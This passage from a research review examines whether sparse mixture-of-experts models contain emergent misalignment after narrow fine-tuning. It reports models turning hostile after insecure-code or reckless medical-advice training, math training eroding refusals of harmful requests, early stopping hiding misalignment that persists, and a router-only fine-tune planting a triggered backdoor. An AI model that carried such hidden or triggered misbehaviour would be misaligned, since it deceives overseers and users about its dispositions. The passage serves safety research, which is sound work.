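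The researchers' main explanation is that training on code mostly changed the experts for code and left those for conversation alone. They also suggest that the Mamba layers block the transfer, or that NVIDIA's safety training was unusually robust. The experiment had no dense version of Nemotron for comparison, so its results don't favour any of these explanations over the others. Several modest-sized dense models also resist insecure code about as well.

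### GPT-4o and twelve open models

The evidence on those dense models comes from *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), which repeated the GPT-4o experiment and extended it to 12 open models, five dense and seven sparse. Schreiber and Goldstein trained one copy of each open model on insecure code and another on secure code, and ran nearly every pair with two random seeds. The LoRA adapters covered both attention and feed-forward layers. Training took 43 steps, a single pass through 5,400 examples.

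Each copy was tested for misalignment on 240 unfinished sentences about subjects such as deception, violence and power, and completed each sentence three times. One began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship, but after training on insecure code it described tracking the person down with a gun. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each completion from 0 to 10 for alignment. The effect of insecure code is the average score of the secure-code copy minus that of the insecure-code copy, so a positive number means the insecure-code copy was less aligned.

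| Model | Type | Total parameters (billions) | Effect, first seed | Effect, second seed | Runs with significant harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | sparse | 671 | +3.06 | +4.42 | 2 of 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | sparse | 671 | +1.34 | +2.29 | 1 of 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | sparse | 235 | +1.02 | +1.21 | 2 of 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | sparse | 120 | +0.11 | +0.35 | 0 of 2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | dense | 70 | +0.99 | +2.06 | 1 of 2 |
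| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | dense | 70 | +0.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | sparse | 30 | +0.34 | +1.00 | 1 of 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | sparse | 30 | +0.29 | +0.24 | 0 of 2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | sparse | 20 | −1.46 | −0.48 | 0 of 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | dense | 8 | +0.07 | not available | 0 of 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | dense | 8 | +0.22 | +0.18 | 0 of 2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | dense | 4 | −0.28 | +0.28 | 0 of 2 |

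DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both sparse, were the only open models to show significant harm on both seeds. DeepSeek-V3.1's effect averaged 3.74 points over its two seeds, compared with 2.38 for GPT-4o on the same scale. The small dense models hardly changed. Sparsity therefore isn't needed to explain Nemotron's near-zero rate, because a model of 30 billion parameters might well have changed little after insecure-code training with any architecture.

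Schreiber and Goldstein found that the effect grows with total size, with a correlation of $r = 0.67$ ($p = 0.012$) across the 13 models. For GPT-4o, they used an outside estimate of 200 billion parameters. They knew that sparse models had been less vulnerable in earlier results, such as those from the matched dense and sparse pairs in the next section, but thought this held only at small scale. Because both of their large sparse models were misaligned, they concluded that size matters more than architecture.

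Betley and colleagues also report more emergent misalignment in larger models. In their experiments, GPT-4.1 showed more than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o-mini showed almost none. They think a model has to infer the malicious intention behind the training data to become misaligned, and a weak model can't do that. If they are right, a weak model staying aligned after this training is not evidence that its architecture protected it.

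Size predicts misalignment less reliably among smaller models, as the Gemma results showed. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite a study of models between 1 and 32 billion parameters in which larger models were less misaligned, though not significantly. They acknowledge that most of their correlation comes from the models above 200 billion parameters, and that a difference between model families could explain it.

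Two other groups found the effect in very large sparse models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment after insecure-code training in Qwen3-235B-A22B and in Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which, according to its name, uses 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters at a time. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports broad misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1. All three studies used LoRA adapters. These results make it unlikely that the misalignment in the two large models is an artifact of one benchmark, and they show that insecure-code training can cause broad misalignment in very sparse models.

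### Does sparsity predict the effect?

The developers publish enough information to rank the models by sparsity. The expert counts below exclude always-on experts, which DeepSeek-V3.1 and Nemotron both have.

| Model | Experts active per layer | Share of experts | Parameters active (billions) | Share of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 25% | 13 of 47 | 28% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 of 32 | 12.5% | 3.6 of 21 | 17% |
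| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6.3% | 3.3 of 30.5 | 11% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 8 of 128 | 6.3% | 22 of 235 | 9% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B | 6 of 128 | 4.7% | about 3 of 32 | about 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 of 128 | 3.1% | 5.1 of 117 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8 of 256 | 3.1% | 37 of 671 | 6% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the largest effect of any model that Schreiber and Goldstein tested, including GPT-4o. It is sparser than all three workshop models by either measure, so it should be among the safest models here if the workshop correlation held in general.

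Expert counts don't separate the misaligned models from the others either. Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-235B-A22B come from the same developer and have identical expert counts. The larger one was misaligned on both seeds, while the instruction-trained version of the smaller one showed no significant effect. DeepSeek-V3.1 runs the same share of its experts as gpt-oss-120b, which showed no significant effect.

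Among the seven sparse versions in Schreiber and Goldstein's study, those that run a smaller share of their experts tend to have larger effects, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. The workshop study found a correlation in the opposite direction. Seven versions of five designs are too few to establish that sparsity does harm, and the sparsest models are also among the biggest. But this result deserves at least as much weight as the workshop study's, which comes from three models.

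Sparsity might still help a little while size does more damage. The study can't rule out that a dense model with 671 billion parameters would have been even worse than DeepSeek-V3.1, because all its open models above 70 billion parameters are sparse and OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4o's design. Schreiber and Goldstein's claim that size outweighs architecture is therefore plausible but not proven. They had no large dense model to compare with the large sparse ones, though Meta's Llama-3.1-405B would have been an obvious candidate.

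Schreiber and Goldstein measured model size by total parameters because the full set may influence what a model learns in fine-tuning. If ranked by active parameters, the two 70-billion-parameter Llamas would come first, ahead of DeepSeek-V3.1 with 37 billion, but one of those Llamas showed no harm. The number of parameters active on each token, which sparsity reduces, therefore seems a poor guide to how far the effects of insecure-code training spread.

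Neither size nor sparsity explains the differences between versions of the same model. DeepSeek-V3.1 and its base version have the same architecture, but the effect was about twice as large in the chat model. For Qwen3-30B, the effect was larger in the base version. The training that turns a base model into an assistant can evidently increase or reduce the effect. Models that started out better aligned lost more alignment when trained on insecure code, but this seems to reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning, since starting alignment didn't predict the difference between copies trained on insecure code and copies trained on secure code.

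### One model, opposite results

gpt-oss-20b is a warning against reading too much into any single measurement. Unlike Minegishi and colleagues, Schreiber and Goldstein found no harm from insecure code in this model, and on both seeds the insecure-code copy actually scored slightly better than the secure-code copy. One study used open-ended questions and the other unfinished sentences, with different judges and different fine-tuning settings. A correlation built from a few such models could change direction with the choice of questions.

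Domingues and colleagues think this is a common problem. Most studies of emergent misalignment rely on a few questions and a single judge, and the measured rate of misalignment changes with the questions, the judge and the thresholds for what counts as misaligned. A model that has only lost ability can also look misaligned. Two models with the same overall rate can also misbehave differently, for instance if one is more deceptive and the other uses more toxic language.

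They also point out a weakness in the usual control for insecure code. In 12 of their 13 datasets, the good and bad answers respond to the same requests, but the insecure-code dataset shares less than 5% of its requests with the secure-code dataset. When two copies of a model trained on these two datasets behave differently, part of the difference could come from the requests. This affects dense and sparse models alike, so it wouldn't by itself create a difference between them, but it makes small effects harder to trust.

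Results also vary with the random seed. Five of the 12 open models showed significant harm on at least one seed, and three of those five did so on only one. With a single seed, any of those three could easily have appeared safe. The Nemotron result is a bit more reliable than this suggests, because its two insecure-code runs used different training methods and both ended near zero.

### Stopping before the lesson spreads

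Schreiber and Goldstein also tested an architecture-independent way to keep a lesson narrow. They saved checkpoints about every five steps and measured how well the model had learned to write insecure code and how misaligned it was elsewhere. For each run that ended in significant misalignment, they looked for the last checkpoint at which the insecure and secure copies didn't differ significantly.

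In DeepSeek-V3.1, that was step 8 on both seeds, after about 1,000 examples. By then the model had learned 93% of the insecure-code task on one seed and all of it on the other. Across the seven sparse and dense runs with significant misalignment, the average share of the task learned by that point was also 93%. Five runs had learned at least 90%, and the other two had learned 75% and 87%. In terms of $R$, the on-domain effect was almost complete while the off-domain effect was still too small to detect, so the same model can look well contained at one step and badly contained thirty steps later.

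Sparse routing can't be the reason for the delay, because the delay also appeared in the dense Llama-3.1-70B, which showed no significant misalignment until after step 28 in its one affected run. The delay also complicates comparisons between architectures. If experts in a sparser model learn more slowly, a fixed training run may end before the misalignment begins, and the model will seem safer than it would after a few more steps.

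A checkpoint without a significant difference could still have some misalignment, since a test with 720 completions per copy could miss a small effect. Betley and colleagues continued training on insecure code past the first pass and found that the probability of misaligned answers levelled off, so the title's idea that misalignment comes from overtraining needs some qualification.

Schreiber and Goldstein needed a different approach for GPT-4o because OpenAI's fine-tuning service returns only the finished model. They lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to 3% of the default. The model kept 97.7% of its performance on the insecure-code task, and its misalignment fell by about three quarters. Adjusting the learning rate worked less well for Zhang and colleagues, who trained on risky financial advice, so the benefit may depend on the dataset.

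Misalignment from medical advice was much harder to contain. After fine-tuning on reckless advice, all 12 open models became significantly misaligned, including gpt-oss-20b and the others that had resisted insecure code. On average, the last clean checkpoint came when the models had made only 39% of their progress on the training data, and no model stayed clean to 90%. The effect was again stronger in larger models ($r = 0.90$).

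Some of that harm may not count as spread, because the test sentences included questions about safety and harm, which medical advice also covers. Domingues and colleagues avoid this problem by removing test questions on the same subject as the training domain. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, is a fairer comparison, and 7 of the 12 models did worse on it after the medical training. Still, the result weakens the case for sparsity as a safeguard. The workshop study also used unsafe medical advice, and its two sparsest models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B, were among those that became misaligned here.

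Stopping early may also hide misalignment that has already begun. Schreiber and Goldstein gave early-stopped models a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) that encouraged bad behaviour. When told to be evil, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 36% for the copy trained on secure code and 74% for the fully trained copy. Under several hostile prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, nearly as often as its fully trained copy and about twice as often as its secure-code copy. Of these two sparse models, early stopping seems to have prevented much of the misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 but mostly hidden it in Qwen3-235B.

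Repairing a model afterwards carries a similar risk. *Conditional misalignment* reports the results of fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3.1, after its insecure-code training, on up to 43,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. Training on more examples made the model less misaligned on the standard questions. But when a system prompt about coding preceded the questions, the misalignment persisted even after training on all 43,000.

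## Mathematics training in four pairs of dense and sparse models

Comparing each sparse model with a dense one from the same family tests sparsity more fairly than comparing models from different developers. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this with four pairs in *When Thinking Backfires*.

The researchers fine-tuned the models on mathematics data that contained nothing harmful. Several models still became more willing to help with harmful requests, an effect they call reasoning-induced misalignment. The training weakened these models' existing habit of refusing such requests. It taught no bad behavior to contain, unlike the training in the insecure-code experiments. A sparse model would help here if it could learn mathematics without weakening the habit of refusing.

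To measure refusal, Yan and colleagues used HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful requests in ten categories such as malware, fraud and physical harm. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as misaligned. The misalignment rate in this experiment is therefore the share of harmful requests that a model goes along with. Complying with such requests is a narrower kind of misalignment than the deception and hostility in the insecure-code studies.

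### How well the pairs match

The researchers tried to match the models in each pair on training data, training procedure, release date and number of active parameters.

| Dense model | Parameters (billions) | MoE counterpart | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Experts active per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 | 3 | 8 of 128 |
| Phi3.5-Mini | 4 | Phi3.5-MoE | 42 | 7 | 2 of 16 |
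| Mistral-7B | 7 | Mixtral-8x7B | 47 | 13 | 2 of 8 |
| OLMo2-1B | 1 | OLMoE | 7 | 1 | 8 of 64 |

The models in each pair are only loosely matched. Each MoE model has roughly seven to ten times as many parameters as its dense counterpart, and two of them also use nearly twice as many parameters per token. Training also differs within pairs. For example, OLMo2-1B belongs to a later generation of Ai2's models than OLMoE.

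The difference in size could affect the result in either direction. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports that larger models are more vulnerable to attacks in most open model families, though without a consistent trend. If the same holds after mathematics training, the MoE models start at a disadvantage. But a larger network also has more room to learn mathematics without overwriting what it learned before. The same paper reports that the safest flagship models use MoE designs, but describes the architecture's effect as unclear.

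Yan and colleagues also compared a dense and an MoE model of similar total size, although this comparison involved no training. Qwen3 models have an optional mode in which they write out their reasoning before answering. Turning it on raised the misalignment rate from 7.6% to 23.1% in the dense Qwen3-32B and from 7.4% to 14.1% in the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the increase was 25.7 points for the dense model and 4.8 for the MoE model.

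The MoE model's 6.7-point rise on HEx-PHI is weak evidence for sparsity, because it is ordinary for a model with few active parameters. Among the smaller dense models, Qwen3-4B rose by 7.6 points and Qwen3-8B by 6.0. The MoE model's mathematics scores are also odd. Written reasoning raised accuracy from 8–15% to 35–43% in the dense models, but only from 41.7% to 42.1% in the MoE model. Perhaps the switch didn't fully stop the MoE model from reasoning, in which case its smaller rise in misalignment means little.

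### Changes after training

For the main experiment, Yan and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on the attention and feed-forward layers of all eight models. Three of the datasets contain ordinary mathematics: MATH401 (401 arithmetic calculations), MATH500 (500 problems on many topics) and GSM8k (over 7,400 school word problems with worked solutions).

The other two contain longer solutions to GSM8k-style problems, which GPT-4o-mini edited in opposite ways. One version removes lazy habits of reasoning, which the researchers call effort-minimizing patterns, and the other adds them. For example, a model might try to confirm its first answer instead of checking it, fall back on familiar shortcuts, or follow only part of the instructions. GPT-4o-mini was told to leave the final answers unchanged.

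The table gives the change in misalignment rate, in percentage points:

| Model | Type | MATH401 | MATH500 | GSM8k | Clean long solutions | Effort-minimizing solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | dense | +12.17 | +10.45 | +8.70 | −5.69 | +22.17 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoE | −0.41 | −2.38 | −0.05 | −2.07 | +21.07 |
| Phi3.5-Mini | dense | +1.46 | −0.55 | +5.75 | −6.77 | +21.27 |
| Phi3.5-MoE | MoE | 0.00 | +0.97 | +0.67 | −0.65 | +5.73 |
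| Mistral-7B | dense | −2.61 | +2.49 | +11.28 | +0.30 | +7.66 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | MoE | +3.98 | +4.80 | +14.18 | +29.20 | +36.00 |
| OLMo2-1B | dense | −4.70 | −3.73 | +0.29 | +1.00 | +0.29 |
| OLMoE | MoE | −2.40 | −4.42 | −0.42 | −0.72 | +4.63 |
| **Published average** | dense | +1.58 | +2.17 | +6.51 | −2.94 | +12.85 |
| **Published average** | MoE | +0.29 | −0.26 | +3.60 | +6.44 | +16.77 |

(The rows for dense models on clean solutions average −2.79, and those for MoE models on effort-minimizing solutions average 16.86. The discrepancies are too small to matter.)

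On average, misalignment rose less in the MoE models on all three ordinary datasets, and Yan and colleagues concluded that MoE models are less vulnerable. Their closing discussion rightly limits this conclusion to those three datasets, since misalignment rose more on average in the MoE models on both edited datasets. The individual pairs don't support a summary that calls MoE models consistently less vulnerable. Across four pairs and five datasets, the MoE model did better in exactly 10 of 20 comparisons. Qwen3-30B-A3B did better than its partner on four of the five datasets, and Mixtral on none.

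Even the difference on GSM8k, the largest of the three in favour of MoE, is weak evidence. Across the four pairs, the gap ranges from 8.75 points in favour of the MoE model to 2.90 points against it, and a paired t-test gives $p \approx 0.33$. With 300 requests, one percentage point is three answers.

The higher MoE average in the last column depends heavily on Mixtral and isn't good evidence that sparse models are more sensitive to lazy reasoning. Without the Mistral pair, the averages for effort-minimizing solutions are 14.6 points for dense models and 10.5 for MoE models, which reverses the order. Mixtral also rose by 29 points on the *clean* solutions, so most of its 36-point rise can't come from lazy reasoning. The additional rise from clean to effort-minimizing solutions is also larger in the dense models, averaging 15.6 points compared with 10.4 in the MoE models.

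Something about Mistral's family of models, such as lighter safety training, would explain Mixtral's poor result at least as well as its low sparsity. Mixtral has the fewest experts and runs the largest share of them, but Mistral-7B, which has no experts, also had a larger rise on GSM8k than any other dense model. Greater sparsity did not consistently go with a smaller rise either. Qwen3-30B-A3B, the sparsest of the four sparse models, had the second-largest rise on effort-minimizing solutions, almost four times that of Phi3.5-MoE.

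It is also debatable whether the last dataset is harmless. Yan and colleagues stress that the effort-minimizing solutions reach correct answers and contain no harmful information. But they instructed GPT-4o-mini to inject a "misbehavior style", including overconfidence and invented justifications. A model could learn general carelessness from such data, which would make the dataset similar to, though milder than, the bad advice in the emergent misalignment experiments.

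### A control without the mathematics

Any fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, whatever the subject. To separate this from the effect of reasoning, Yan and colleagues rewrote GSM8k, keeping each problem's story but changing the question to one whose answer the model can copy from the story. In one original problem, Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the question is how many she sold in total. In the rewritten version, the question is what she sold.

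Training on the copying questions changed the misalignment rate by −0.05 points on average, compared with +5.27 for the original problems. Misalignment fell in six models but rose by 7.16 points in Mistral-7B and by 13.31 in Mixtral. Most of the increase in these two models after training on GSM8k would apparently have occurred without any mathematics.

Subtracting each model's change after copying from its change after GSM8k gives a better estimate of what the reasoning itself did:

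| Pair | Dense model | MoE model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 10.88 | 3.61 |
| Phi3.5 | 6.30 | 5.32 |
| Mistral | 4.12 | 3.33 |
| OLMo | 5.06 | 3.97 |

These four pairs provide the best argument for sparse models in the study, though Yan and colleagues don't make it. The MoE model did better in every pair, including the Mistral one. If architecture made no difference, that would happen one time in 16. But apart from Qwen3, the gaps are only about one point each, or three answers out of 300. The appendix that reports this control gives slightly different GSM8k results for two MoE models than the main table does (16.64 for Mixtral and 0.00 for Phi3.5-MoE). Using the main table's values changes the size of the gaps but not their direction.

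A smaller rise could also mean that the MoE models learned less mathematics from the same data. A ratio like $R$ would correct for this difference.

### Neurons that serve refusal and mathematics

According to Yan and colleagues, refusals are lost because some neurons support both refusal and mathematics, so training on one disturbs the other. This idea is related to superposition, but it concerns individual neurons.

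Finding neurons that matter for safety requires requests that differ only in whether the model refuses them. Yan and colleagues created this contrast by adding an explicit criminal purpose to each HEx-PHI request, such as a plan to sell the private information requested. Qwen3-4B complied with 22.94% of the original requests but only 5% of the altered ones. Neurons that respond differently to the two versions may matter for safety, and intervening on them tests whether refusal depends on them.

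Switching off the safety-critical neurons raised misalignment by 13.26%, which supports the claim that refusals depend on them. It also lowered accuracy in mathematics by 18.19%. The researchers don't say which models these averages cover. By the ablation test, refusal in these networks is not a module, because removing its neurons does at least as much damage to mathematics. Neurons that matter for nearly everything would produce the same pattern, so the two figures don't establish a special link between refusal and mathematics. Measuring a third skill, such as translation, would help to tell the two cases apart.

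The researchers then measured the conflict during training with a score called the reciprocal activation shift. It combines two changes in the same group of neurons: how far their activity on safety inputs falls ($\delta_{\text{safe}}^-$) and how far their activity on mathematics rises ($\delta_{\text{math}}^+$). The score is meant to be high only when both happen together. The name suggests a harmonic mean, and Yan and colleagues test the score against the arithmetic and geometric means of the same two quantities. On that reading,

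$$\text{RAS} = \frac{2\,\delta_{\text{safe}}^-\,\delta_{\text{math}}^+}{\delta_{\text{safe}}^- + \delta_{\text{math}}^+}$$

If safety activity in one group of neurons falls by 0.4 and mathematics activity rises by 0.4, the score is $2 \times 0.16 / 0.8 = 0.4$. In another group, safety activity falls by only 0.1 while mathematics activity rises by 0.7. The arithmetic mean is again 0.4, but the score drops to $2 \times 0.07 / 0.8 = 0.175$ because mathematics activity rose without much loss of safety activity.

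In Qwen3-4B, the score correlated with the misalignment rate over eight checkpoints of GSM8k training ($r = 0.89$, $p = 0.003$). For randomly chosen neurons, the correlation was −0.67. The evidence from the other models is less convincing. The correlation was 0.71 in both Mistral-7B and OLMo2-1B, which is barely significant with eight points, and 0.30 in Phi3.5-Mini. In OLMo2-1B, the correlation was almost as high for random neurons (0.68), and higher for a simple measure of how far the model's output had drifted from the original (0.89).

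All four of these models are dense. Perhaps an MoE model suffers less because routing sends mathematics and harmful requests to different experts, so the same neurons don't have to serve both. That would be containment through separate function, and comparing the reciprocal activation shift in dense and MoE models could test it. Yan and colleagues left that comparison to future work, so their mechanism doesn't yet explain the difference between the two types of model.

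In Qwen3-4B, Yan and colleagues found attention heads, mostly in the lower layers, that help the model refuse when written reasoning is off. Switching them off weakened the internal signal for refusal more than switching off random heads did. Attention heads lie outside the experts in an MoE model, so if refusal works similarly there, separate experts could protect only part of it.

### Attempts to reproduce the effect

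The effect is not easy to reproduce. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, fine-tuned several dense models on 10,000 examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning. They counted the effect as present only if safety got worse while reasoning held steady or improved. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B met this criterion, and their rates of harmful answers on HEx-PHI rose from 10% to 20% and from 13% to 25%, respectively. The 14B version did not meet it in either of two runs, and Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 3 3B did not meet it either. Qwen2.5-3B also did not meet it when trained on a different mathematics dataset.

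If dense models of similar size vary this much, an MoE model that keeps its refusals may do so because of its model family or the dataset. Four pairs are too few to average out such differences.

To see what the two affected models had lost, Zhu and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity, one to detect whether a request was harmful and another to predict whether the model would refuse it. After fine-tuning, the first was still 98% accurate, while the second did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. So the models still detected harmful requests but had stopped acting on that knowledge. This is a fairly clean case of a disposition changing while the related knowledge stays in place, and a containment design that isolates only the knowledge would not have prevented it.

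Their explanation uses directions in the residual stream instead of shared neurons. One direction separates correct from incorrect reasoning, and another separates refusing from complying. In the middle and later layers, the two point slightly away from each other (an average cosine of about −0.13), so improving at reasoning would push the model a little towards compliance. The 7B model moved that way in the layers that seem to determine refusal. In the 3B model, the shifts had different signs in different layers and nearly cancelled out, so the explanation fits it less well.

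Penalizing movement along the refusal direction restored safety in both models and preserved their reasoning scores. When the penalty covered too few layers, the shift reappeared in uncovered layers, and Zhu and colleagues had to extend the penalty to more layers. Blocking features in Llama-3.1-8B failed in a similar way.

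## Whether the parts of a sparse model do separate jobs

The case for containment through sparsity, including the idea that routing protects refusals from mathematics training, assumes that different experts do separate jobs. Researchers can test this by ablation, in which they switch off the experts that a subject uses most and check what else the model does worse. Ablation is a better test than recording which experts run on which text. Those records can't settle the question, because an expert can run on a text without affecting the output much.

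### Six families of experts in Command A+

Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, ran this test on Cohere's Command A+. Each layer has 128 experts, of which 8 run on any one token, and an additional expert that always runs. The researchers recorded which experts the router chose for six kinds of text: Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general reasoning. For each kind, they picked the 16 experts used most heavily compared with other text. They fixed these six families of experts, and the job they expected each to do, before switching anything off, so they couldn't later choose the families with the clearest results.

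They then switched off one family at a time and measured how much worse the model became at predicting each kind of text. A family counted as a module if it met two conditions. First, removing it had to harm predictions of its own kind of text more than removing 16 random experts did, by two standard deviations above the average of about ten random draws. Second, the harm to any other kind of text had to be at most a third of the harm to its own.

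Prediction error here is measured in nats per token. It is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A rise of $x$ nats multiplies the model's perplexity by $e^x$. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token.

Without the Arabic family, the error on Arabic text rose by 1.80 nats. Since $e^{1.80} \approx 6$, perplexity went up about sixfold, from 8.2 to 49. The limit set by the random experts was 0.64 nats, so the family easily met the first condition. Its worst side effect was a rise of 0.43 nats on English, and $0.43/1.80 = 0.24$, which is below a third. The other families did less well:

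| Family switched off | Rise in error on its own text (nats) | Limit from random experts | Worst side effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | 0.24 |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | 0.33 |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | 0.59 |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | 0.22 |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | 0.35 |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | not given | n/a |

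Arabic, Spanish and mathematics pass on these figures. Only Arabic passes a stricter rule that Salomone and colleagues also applied, which requires the high end of the uncertainty range for the side effect to be below a third of the low end for the intended effect.

Spanish was a borderline case, since it reached the one-third limit by only 0.002 nats. Its side effect on Arabic stayed under the limit on a first set of passages and reached it only when the researchers switched to Wikipedia articles. The Spanish and Arabic families share 2 of their 16 experts, the overlap expected from two random sets of 16, so a special link between the two lists probably doesn't explain the side effect.

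Mathematics has the lowest ratio in the table, below even Arabic, but its effects are small relative to their uncertainty. The separation also fails when the measure is correct answers instead of predicted text. Removing the mathematics family lowered accuracy by 16 points on a mathematics test and by 11 points on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, a ratio of about 0.7. The samples are tiny (16 points is four problems out of 25), but the researchers offer a plausible explanation, which is that solving a mathematics problem uses reasoning that other subjects also need, and predicting a short answer may not need that reasoning.

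The two measures differ in the other direction for code. Removing the code family had no effect on the model's score on 60 programming problems, but it raised the error on the text of those problems by 1.29 nats and the error on mathematics problems by 0.62 nats. So these experts clearly process code and contribute to mathematics, but it is unknown whether the model needs them to write programs.

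Even the Arabic result is clean only compared with the others. A rise of 0.43 nats means that English perplexity went up by more than half, which no developer would accept in order to remove a failure. The table also compares side effects only between languages or between skills, not between a language and a skill.

Arabic may be a special case because it has its own script, so a router can recognise it from a single token. Salomone and colleagues suggest that surface properties like script separate more easily than computations do, though Chinese also has its own script and didn't pass. A router can't recognise a tendency to flatter or deceive from a single token.

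### How far to trust the result

A test that hardly ever finds modules might be insensitive. To check this, the researchers applied their routing analysis to Qwen3-30B-A3B, in which *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had already found separate experts for languages and for tasks. They measured the overlap between two sets of experts as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. In Qwen3, the average overlap was 0.60 between two languages but only 0.19 between a language and a task. In Command A+, the figures were 0.49 and 0.40, so its languages and skills hardly separate.

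This control shows that the analysis can find separate routing where it exists. It is weaker evidence about the ablations, because the Qwen3 figures show which experts run, not what fails when they are removed. The analysis also lacked a negative control (a model known to have no modules), which would show how often the method finds modules by mistake.

The way the researchers built the families may have hidden some modules. A family appears to be a list of 16 expert numbers that they switched off in every layer. Expert 30 in one layer has no built-in connection with expert 30 in the next, so this method would have trouble finding a skill that uses different numbers in different layers. Compression of the model's weights doesn't explain the shortage of confirmed modules. The main experiment stored expert weights in 4 bits, but a repeat at full precision again confirmed only Arabic, with a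 rise of 1.81 nats. Spanish, a borderline case, now missed the one-third limit by 0.015.

The study covers one main model and uses a single random seed, with 80 to 150 texts of each kind in the main comparison. Salomone and colleagues didn't test any family for safety behaviour, so their evidence concerns knowledge and skills and gives no direct information about dispositions.

Qwen3's cleaner structure would only partly help with containment. According to Bandarkar and colleagues, models use different experts for different languages mainly in the first and last layers, and much the same experts for every language in the middle layers. When they tested this by making the router favour the middle-layer experts used for a task in English, the models did 1–2% better on the same task in other languages, with similar gains across three models and more than 15 languages. Favouring language-specific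 experts, or intervening in other layers, made performance worse. So the parts of the model that do the task seem to be shared across languages, and a bad habit learned from English data would probably appear in other languages too.

### Busy experts and important experts

A developer who wants to cut out a failure has to know which experts carry it, and the router's choices are a poor guide to this. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested four common statistics, including how often an expert runs and how strongly it responds, in three MoE models. At each of 200 positions in a text, for each statistic and layer, they switched off the active expert with the highest rating, then the one with the lowest. If the statistic were a good guide, switching off the highest-rated expert should hurt the model's prediction more. None of the 60 combinations of statistic,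 layer and model showed a reliable difference of that kind.

The likely reason is redundancy. When Engmann and colleagues removed seven of the eight active experts in a single early or middle layer of OLMoE-1B-7B, the average error rose by less than 0.083 nats, or about 9% in perplexity. Only the last layer was fragile. Removing two experts there raised the error by 0.155 nats, and removing seven raised it by 0.431. Similarly, when Salomone and colleagues switched off up to 32 of the Command A+ experts used most across all kinds of text, accuracy on the general test declined gradually, by about 11 points in all.

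Redundancy makes a model robust, but it also makes failures harder to remove. If several experts have learned the same bad behavior, switching off one will change little, and the developer may wrongly conclude that this expert did not contribute to the failure.

Some evidence does favour sparse models. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) measured how well a single neuron's activation predicts whether a text contains a given concept, such as a part of speech or a LaTeX command. Across 12 models and 58 concepts, the best neuron in an MoE model usually did better than the best neuron in a dense one, and the advantage grew as routing became sparser. OLMoE-1B-7B beat the dense OLMo-7B, which uses about seven times as many parameters on each token. This suggests that sparse routing reduces superposition, the overlap between features that could let training on insecure code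 strengthen toxic features.

But the comparison favours MoE models in two ways. Herbst and colleagues took the best result from any expert in any layer, and an MoE model has many more neurons to choose from. They also tested each expert only on the tokens the router sends to it, so the router had already partly sorted them. Even a network whose neurons each respond to one concept can still use all of those concepts together to produce its behaviour.

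Herbst and colleagues describe experts as specialists in small operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, whereas Lasy and colleagues describe them as bundles of unrelated features. Lasy and colleagues also found that each expert's tokens come from the different sources in a large mixed text collection in roughly the same proportions as the collection itself. Neither account is consistent with an expert that handles a whole field such as biology or programming. Writing insecure code requires most of the same small operations as writing secure code, so switching off the experts used for one would damage the other.

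### A failure that sits in the router

Fine-tuning can introduce a failure even when every expert is frozen. In *Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, researchers trained only the router of OLMoE-1B-7B. Afterwards, the model showed an unwanted behaviour on about 99.8% of inputs that contained a particular trigger, while its accuracy on ordinary inputs held up.

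The researchers then switched off one expert in each layer, the one that received inputs with the trigger unusually often. The behaviour fell to about 23%. Switching off comparable experts as a control had little effect, and the pattern held over eight random seeds. Most of the drop came from switching off a single expert in layer 2. Inputs with the trigger were already reaching this expert before the router training, but its output for them didn't produce the behaviour.

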